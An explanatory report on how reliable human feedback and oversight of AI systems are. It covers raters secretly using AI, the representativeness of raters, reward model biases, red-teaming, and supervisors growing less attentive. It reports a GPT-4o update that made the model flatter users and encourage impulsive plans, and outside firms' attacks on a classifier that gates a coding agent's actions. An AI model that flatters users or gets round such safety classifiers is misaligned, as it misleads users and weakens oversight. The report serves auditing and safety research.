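Raters who only click on the better of two answers leave no text to check for signs of AI. Having AI choose saves them no typing, but it spares them reading both answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, a third of the suspected AI users failed a reading check that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all passed. These people may have used AI for the written answers but clicked carelessly themselves. If raters do the same, the rates of AI use found in written surveys overstate how many preference clicks come from AI, but the clicks made by humans may be careless.

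AI can influence a rater's labels even when the rater makes the final choice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators who labelled texts, some of them with AI suggestions on screen. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels closer to the AI's. Models then scored much higher when evaluated against those labels.

To detect copied clicks, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement between raters that AI can't explain. The method has three main steps:

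1. The developer has an AI model answer the same questions as the raters.
2. The developer groups the questions by the model's answer, for example all those where it preferred answer A.
3. Within each group, the developer compares how often two raters agree on the same question with how often their answers match across different questions. The difference is the score.

Suppose the model prefers A in 100 comparisons, but B is better in 20. Two careful raters, each right 90% of the time, agree on the same question 82% of the time. Their answers to different questions match about 62% of the time, and the difference gives them a score of 20 points. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so she matches a careful rater 74% of the time whether or not the questions are the same, and scores zero. Agreement alone would not reveal the copying, since two people who copy the same model agree every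 time.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, after replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some mostly gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% under four other methods. Some original raters still scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult questions or had also cheated. The score is therefore better for tracking a pool of raters than for accusing one person.

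The method also works best when the developer correctly guesses which model raters are using. It relies on people agreeing with each other in ways that the model doesn't reproduce. GPT-4 didn't reproduce this agreement, but newer models may come closer. A rater can also evade detection by forming her own view and then blending it with the model's.

High agreement among raters can be a sign that they are passing their work to AI. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, far more than people did. If agreement among human raters suddenly rises while the tasks and instructions stay the same, the developer should suspect AI use before assuming the raters have improved.

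### Expert contractors

Some expert rating work involves writing as well as giving ratings. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors for OpenAI who read a ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Reviewers can check the summaries and critiques for signs of AI, but they can tell little from the ratings alone about whether a contractor used it.

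For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had been fired for using AI. One of the three admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for such projects, said that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it removes anyone it confirms has used it.

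One internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI detectors, because detectors are unreliable. It also forbids reviewers to explain their suspicions, since contractors could then hide AI use more easily. But this makes it hard for innocent contractors to defend themselves, because they don't know what looked suspicious.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, already had this problem between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents described by Futurism. Its programme to train Google's AI was supposed to employ experts, but contributors flooded it with spam, including reasoning written by GPT models, and many were still paid.

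These accounts show that hiring for expertise doesn't prevent hidden delegation, but none shows how often it happens. The dismissals include only people whom reviewers caught, and contractors who speak to a journalist may not be typical. To estimate the rate, a company could apply the same keystroke rule to a random sample of its experts' written work and publish the result.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. Checking for AI use would not catch this person, but planting errors probably would.

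## Checking whom paid raters and product feedback represent

Even when every rating comes from a person, the raters may differ from the people whose judgement the developer wants. An auditor can check for this by comparing the two groups. OpenAI's early raters are a useful first case because OpenAI described them in some detail.

### InstructGPT's 40 raters

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters as contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of the values and data behind language models, reports that about 53% of them lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, and the numbers of men and women were almost equal.

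OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Selecting for agreement removes people who see things differently, which is a drawback if the raters are meant to represent the public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The figure was 77.3% among a separate group who had supplied none of the training data.

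Information about raters can have a selection bias of its own. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 raters who filled in an optional, anonymous questionnaire tended to be white and American. Those who didn't fill it in may have been different.

A count of raters can also hide how unevenly the work is divided. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of web searches, used 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data. An auditor can allow for this by calculating the effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the work. If the five supplied 10% each and the other 51 split the rest equally, the effective number is 18, and a less equal split within either group would lower it. If two of the five had left, the pool would have lost about 4% of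 its members but a fifth of its judgements.

*Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information about the raters for GPT-4.

### Which differences matter

To compare a pool with its target population, an auditor needs four kinds of record:

- **For each judgement:** a code for the rater, the date and time, the subject, the version of the instructions, and the models that wrote the answers.
- **For each rater:** traits that could plausibly affect the judgement, such as first language, profession and how recently she practised it.
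- **For each rater:** the share of planted errors she catches and the share of correct items she wrongly rejects.
- **For the target population:** the same traits, from usage records or a survey.

The auditor should then compare shares of judgements, since shares of people would hide a case like WebGPT's. A gap between the pool and the target population matters only if the groups judge differently. With two groups, the effect on the average is:

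**Shift = (share in the pool − share in the target population) × (difference between the groups' averages)**

Suppose 75% of an assistant's raters are under 35, but only 40% of its users are. If 60% of younger people and 50% of older people prefer the shorter of two answers, the preference for short answers will be 3.5 percentage points higher among raters than among users (0.35 × 10). But if both age groups are equally careful, each catching 75% of planted errors, the age difference won't affect the share of errors that raters catch.

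Age and country can therefore matter a great deal for questions of taste, dialect or offence. They are poor predictors of how carefully a rater works, because one rater may catch 60% of errors while another of the same age in the same city catches 90%. A developer could replace every careful rater with a hurried one of the same age and nationality, and its demographic figures would not change.

### From crowd workers to professionals

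*You Could Be Next*, an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, examines the market for expert raters (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). It reports that people in the industry worried progress would stall, because chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work.

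The advertised pay is high. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, and Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports $100 or more. But most contractors must either work short days or earn much less than these rates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour.

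Less specialised workers face very different conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the American union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Among workers whose tasks came with an expected completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training.

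A union may reach dissatisfied workers more easily than satisfied ones, so these percentages may not apply to American data workers generally. But they suggest that some careless work results from the employer's time limits. Recruiting people who take more care would not help much if they also had too little time.

### Professionals who are short of work

High pay could reverse the feared skew if it brings experts into rating faster than delegation removes them. It could also attract mainly experts who have lost other work. Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in their spare time, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism, citing Wall Street Journal interviews, mentions a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now critiques AI output for Mercor.

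People without steady work can make up most of a pool of paid raters even if they are a small part of their profession. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copywriters have steady work and 100 don't. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second start rating, the pool has 18 members with steady work and 40 without. Those without steady work are then 69% of the pool and 10% of the profession. If the share of errors they catch is five percentage points lower or higher than their colleagues' share, the pool's average will differ from the profession's by about three points in the same direction.

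Raters who lost their jobs to AI may do better or worse work than raters who still have jobs in their profession. The investigation that 凤凰网 republished follows a writer it calls Katya, who had moved into content marketing before AI automated much of that work. Losing a job this way isn't evidence of how carefully she writes, and she may have more time for each task than someone who starts rating after a full day at the office. But people who have been out of a profession for years may not know its current standards.

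The instability of the work may do more harm than the selection. Mercor put Katya on a project with several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers paused the project two days after she started, then cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. A contractor who expects a project to end suddenly has good reason to work as much as she can while it lasts, even if she is less attentive by the end of the night.

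Her second project also shows the limits of credentials. She judged a chatbot's tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A professional writer can spot poor English, but the learners would know better whether a correction felt discouraging.

The move to professionals has probably made paid raters more expert. Whether it has made them more careful is unknown, because no developer has published how often raters caught errors before and after the change. A developer could test whether the market selects for more or less careful professionals by giving the same material with planted errors to contractors with steady work, contractors without it, and members of the profession who don't normally rate.

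### Who presses the rating buttons

AI developers choose their paid raters, but users decide whether to rate an answer, and few do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google software developers who used an internal coding assistant. They rated about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the software developers, roughly a third, rated anything.

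*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) has the best information about who presses the feedback buttons, from a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and the respondents were mostly young men. While 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons, the survey sought out people who gave feedback, so we can't infer much about users in general from this figure.

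If the pattern holds more widely, product feedback over-represents experienced users, whereas the worry was that it would under-represent them. That could change as experts move their work from chat to automated tools.

Users' satisfaction also affects whether they leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory. Correcting for who had responded raised the estimate to 83%. If the corrected figure is right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, since 0.83/(0.83 + 0.17 × 9.5) is 34%. But the 83% is itself an estimate, and the paper tests its correction method only on simulated feedback.

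People also type more complaints than praise. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of the developers' messages and found that about 7% were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in two public collections of chats. It also reports that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample of prompts, possibly because some users thank a model for helping with things it should have refused.

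Dissatisfied users may eventually leave and so stop complaining. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). As with votes on Stack Overflow, such departures can raise ratings even if the answers are no better.

The mix of feedback can also change because the model improves. Sharma and colleagues point out that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to report, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback.

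### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data may also have contributed.

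Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI went ahead because the users had reacted positively, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on 24 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

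The trial with users was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model corrected false statements.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who pressed the buttons or whether the mix of users had changed, so the episode is not evidence that careful users had stopped rating. An unchanged mix of users might have produced the same result, since careful people can enjoy flattery too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, who would again select themselves.

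Ratings can reward flattery even when most feedback consists of complaints. Training favours answers that score better than the alternatives, so a flattering answer gains an advantage if it draws fewer complaints than an honest one.

### How the mix of raters can tip a model towards flattery

Suppose raters must choose between a correct answer and a flattering one that is wrong. In this invented example, careful raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time and hurried raters choose it 45% of the time. If half the raters are careful, the pool chooses the correct answer 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5% of the time. This falls to 52% if one rater in five is careful, and to 48.5% if one in ten is. When fewer than one in seven are careful, the majority choice is the flattering answer, and a reward model that learns the majority choice scores that answer higher.

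A model can change a lot before the pool reaches that point. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a rater prefers the first. In an idealised version of the training that follows, the model's odds of giving the first answer are multiplied by e^(difference/λ), where λ sets how strongly the training penalises changes from the starting model. In the table, λ is 0.1 and the model originally gave each answer half the time.

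| Careful raters in the pool | Raters choose the correct answer | Model gives the correct answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 62.5% | 99% |
| One in three | 56.7% | 94% |
| One in five | 52% | 69% |
| One in ten | 48.5% | 35% |

The second row matches the earlier example, in which 20 careful and 40 hurried raters remained. Those departures would do limited damage here. A balanced pool would reach the tipping point only if hurried raters were six times as likely to stay as careful ones.

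Majority votes improve accuracy only when raters choose correctly more than half the time. With three raters per item, the majority is correct 53% of the time in the one-in-five pool and 47.8% of the time in the one-in-ten pool.

Real training has more safeguards and complications than this calculation. A reward model learns from many kinds of comparison, most of which don't involve choosing between a truthful answer and a flattering one, and developers combine its scores with other signals. With a larger λ, the same ratings would change the model less.

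### What reward models learn from skewed data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for signs that reward models exaggerate small skews. They examined 2,500 human choices from the data behind four reward models. People chose the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

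The researchers then had an AI model rewrite answers to add one such feature while changing as little else as possible, and collected new human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the jargon pairs, so the models had learned to rely on jargon far more than people do. Their choices differed on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people also tended to like the structured version.

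People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models behaved similarly. But general-purpose models such as GPT-4o chose it 75% to 85% of the time when asked to judge the pairs. A developer that replaced hurried raters with an AI judge could therefore end up with more flattery.

A skew in one source of feedback doesn't always reach the model. After finding that Claude users tended to give favorable thumbs ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. For each prompt, Claude wrote up to 32 answers and the reward model picked the best. Increasing the number of answers barely changed the share of harmful picks. The reward model did not simply reproduce the skew in the thumbs ratings, but it offered little protection against disempowering answers.

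Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favour. She tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from people around the world. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how various groups of people had answered.

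For example, a group might split 50%, 30% and 20% on a question with three ordered answers, while a model splits 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4 steps out of a maximum of two, so their alignment is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. Some of this range may reflect how widely each model spreads its scores, which affects the percentages.

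The models ranked groups in a more consistent order. On the American surveys, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67, but it was 0.91 for income groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models agreed most with people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle also instructed the models to favour a particular group's views, but this did not overcome their biases. On two other datasets, about stereotypes, the biases differed between models.

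These results don't show who the raters were. Elle did not compare the models' opinions with those of the people who had rated their training data, and a reward model also picks up opinions from the text it was trained on before the ratings. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers could train the same starting model twice on the same pairs of answers, once using choices from careful raters and once using choices from hurried ones.

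### Tired or distressed raters

Ratings can also drift while the raters stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit how raters' temporary states, such as mood and attention, affect their ratings. They suspect that the same rater, under sustained strain, comes to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

In one of their examples, 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, which changes how often they prefer a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then shifts by three points, however many ratings the developer collects. Shared working conditions also reduce how much the developer can learn from a large pool of raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within each group is 0.1, the raters provide only as much information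 as about 48 independent ones.

The framework combines existing evidence with claims that nobody has yet tested:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Moderators and safety labellers often work under psychological strain | Documented by earlier research and reporting |
| A shift in one direction survives averaging | Follows mathematically from the paper's assumptions |
| Strain changes which answers preference raters choose | Proposed; no direct measurements |
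| Raters with the same working conditions shift together | Proposed; the correlation of 0.1 is illustrative |
| The shift makes models more emotionally validating | Proposed, with a plan for testing public models |

Outsiders can compare how models respond to distressed users, but any differences they find could come from deliberate design choices. Only companies with records for each rater can test whether raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material. They would need to check whether the same person's choices change during a session or over several weeks, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

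A developer could get a clearer answer from an experiment that plants the same errors at random near the beginning or end of raters' sessions, so that difficulty does not differ between the two. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in care from 75% of errors caught to 70% would take roughly 1,250 planted errors at each end.

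## Keeping red teams and supervisors competent

A tired rater's mistakes are diluted by thousands of other judgements, but a red-teamer or supervisor may be the only person who ever looks at a particular fault, so if they miss it, nobody else will catch it. AI now does part of both red-teaming and supervision, which changes who does the rest, how much practice they get and how much they have to check.

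### Who does red-teaming

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early red team at Anthropic, made up of 324 American crowdworkers. They made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers out of language models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some succeeded much more often than others.

If those 50 contributed equally, the formula applied earlier to WebGPT gives an effective number of red-teamers of at most about 77. Losing 25 of the 50 would then have removed 8% of the team and 40% of its attempts.

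The number of attempts is a poor measure of what a red team finds, because one person can report the same fault a hundred times. A manager should count distinct, confirmed faults and record everyone who found each one, to see which faults only one person found and the team would have missed without them.

Specialist firms now do some of this work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions) replaces the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by company staff and outside firms. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier. It shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could make improvements, and kept other attacks back to check whether the improvements worked beyond the shared examples. Across both sets, the share of attacks that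 the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be at most about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the test amounts to 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

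Automated testing makes attempts easy to repeat, so people make a smaller share of them even if they find as many faults as before. Suppose an automated attacker finds 60 faults in a product. A human team working separately finds 20, of which 15 are among the 60. A manager who counts only the five faults the people added would undervalue their work, which also helps to estimate how many faults remain. The automated attacker found 15 of the people's 20 faults, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all faults, there are 80 in total, and 15 are still undiscovered.

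This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for both to find, and it doesn't work if the two search different parts of the product. A company that gives people only the unusual cases therefore loses this check on its routine testing. Its newer red-teamers also miss the chance to learn on easy faults.

### When users stop approving each step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely users choose to supervise coding agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), compared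 with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default. Some users may therefore have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they had from the start.

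The same figures could mean that people supervise less. Anthropic's study of expertise found that each instruction led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert one. If turns lengthen as much with experience as they do with expertise, the chance that a user interrupts at any given action falls from about 1.0% to 0.8%. Experience and expertise aren't the same, so the real figure may differ. An auditor should still count interruptions per action as well as per turn.

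Even that count doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose 50 of 1,000 turns contain a serious error, and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. Her interruption rate is 9% whether those interruptions stop 40 errors or only ten. In the first case her supervision is well targeted, and in the second she is mostly changing her mind about what she wants.

To tell the difference, Anthropic would need a sample of turns in which someone had independently identified the errors. It would also need to know when the user stepped in, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file is less useful than interrupting it before. To rule out survivorship bias, Anthropic would also have to follow the same people from their first session.

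Auto mode has made the old measure harder to interpret. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so a session without manual approvals no longer shows that the user chose to give them up.

Some evidence suggests that users pay attention selectively. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requested commands are probably safe.

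In a more worrying experiment for the same announcement, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only six, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands.

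The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they probably took less care than engineers responsible for a live service would. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

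Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Approving a long run of harmless commands may have taught them to stop reading. But the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

### Better AI and less effort

Anthropic's testers had to judge for themselves how far to trust the agent. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by contrast, Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's accuracy and told people how accurate theirs was. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job that required mathematics. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability.

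One group of recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

Having AI improved accuracy on average, but recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's recommendations less often. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

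Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. They did better than inexperienced recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI, but worse with the 85%-accurate AI or the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their tendency to think independently, which helped when the AI was often wrong and hurt when it was always right. The recruiters rated their own experience, and 72% rated it high.

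Experience therefore helps supervision only if the expert is right more often than the AI when the two disagree. The experiment doesn't justify buying worse AI, since better incentives or more engaging tasks might produce the same effort. It also lasted only about an hour, and the two imperfect AIs made one error in every four to seven recommendations. Supervisors who see one error in a thousand actions may behave differently.

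### When delegation is rational but lowers quality

Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have been sensible to save effort. In his explanation, a person checks the AI's answer only when she doubts it enough to justify the work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build on this idea in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, which models when a worker's sensible choice harms her employer.

The worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she does the task herself. Let w be her chance of getting the task right unaided, a the AI's chance, and f the share of the AI's errors that she catches. If she delegates, the chance of a correct result is:

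**a + (1 − a) × f × w**

More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker chooses what is best for her, given her reward for a correct result, her loss from a wrong one and her effort. The employer has its own rewards and losses and bears only part of the burden of her effort. In the basic model, she delegates either every task or none, so a small change in her ability or the AI's can switch her from one to the other.

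Execution ability makes delegation less attractive to her because it reduces the effort of doing the task herself. Verification ability makes delegation more attractive because it lets her catch more errors for the same effort.

In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. The worker gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The table applies these settings to workers who each need 2 units of effort to do a task by hand and differ only in verification ability, which is 0, 0.2 or 1 in the model's units.

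| How the worker works | AI errors caught | Tasks done right | Payoff to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates, cannot check | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, checks poorly | 8% | 67% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Delegates, checks well | 59% | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

All three workers benefit from delegating, but the employer gains only when the one who checks well delegates. With these settings, a worker has to catch about a third of the AI's errors for the employer to break even.

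None of the workers is biased or wrong about the AI. They know exactly how often it fails, unlike the overconfident reviewer in Lijo's model. The employer loses under these conditions:

- After the worker's checks, the AI's results are right less often than her own work would be.
- The effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra mistakes cost her.
- The extra mistakes cost the employer more than it gains from her lower effort.

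If she also overestimates the AI, she delegates and skips checks in more situations, and quality falls for more workers.

A better AI can leave the employer worse off. For example, if a quicker worker needs only 1 unit of effort per task and can't check the AI's work at all, she works by hand when given an AI that gets 65% of tasks right, and the employer gets 7.2 units of value. If the AI improves to 70%, she starts to delegate. The share of tasks done right then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's value falls to 6.2.

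Learning to check can briefly have the same effect. With the 65% AI, this quick worker finds delegation worthwhile once she can catch about 35% of errors with reasonable effort, but the employer gains only once she catches about 38%.

The model also predicts that, among people who are equally quick at a task, the better checkers delegate first, leaving the poorer checkers working by hand. The feared skew rests on this premise, which the model derives from effort and reward rather than from observations of people. The prediction applies only to workers quick enough to have a reason not to delegate, since slower workers all delegate whether or not they can check.

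Real data offer little support so far. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician matched an expert panel on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with AI. The AI by itself did so in 14. The clinician took about a third less time per case with AI and, by the model's formula, caught about 9% of its errors. But the difference between 17 and 15 could be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a test.

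The model describes a single moment and leaves out loss of skill. If people who delegate get worse at the task, they have even more reason to delegate and may be less able to correct the errors they find.

### Does unaided skill decline?

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

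In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because the study includes only doctors who worked in both periods, arrivals and departures can't explain the fall. But patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but the patients may have differed in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

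Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Without that information, it is hard to know whether they had lost skill or were searching less thoroughly. A manager could correct less thorough searching much faster than a loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

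A later trial found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference well within chance.

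The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% afterwards. The final rate was higher than the first because four doctors who tended to have higher detection rates did a larger share of the examinations in the final period, when the other three did only 14 to 25 each. If each doctor had done the same share as at the start, the final rate would have been about 30.1%. Pedersen and colleagues also found no significant change from before AI to afterwards in their adjusted analysis.

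Across all 13 doctors, the trial's margin of error rules out a relative decline as large as the Polish one. But the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether instead of alternating between days with and without it. A doctor who expects to have AI again tomorrow may search differently from one who knows it won't return. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as further reassurance.

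The evidence therefore justifies measuring how well people perform without AI, especially where supervisors must take over if the AI fails. It doesn't justify assuming that everyone who works with AI loses skill within months.

### More code than reviewers can read

Reviewers who keep their skills can still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the developers submitted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product.

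Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold, which is more than the percentages alone suggest. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, even though their share of the total fell.

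The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. When He and colleagues followed individual developers from the time each began using AI, they also found that approvals without comment grew faster than reviews with comments. The arrival of less thorough reviewers therefore does not fully explain the change.

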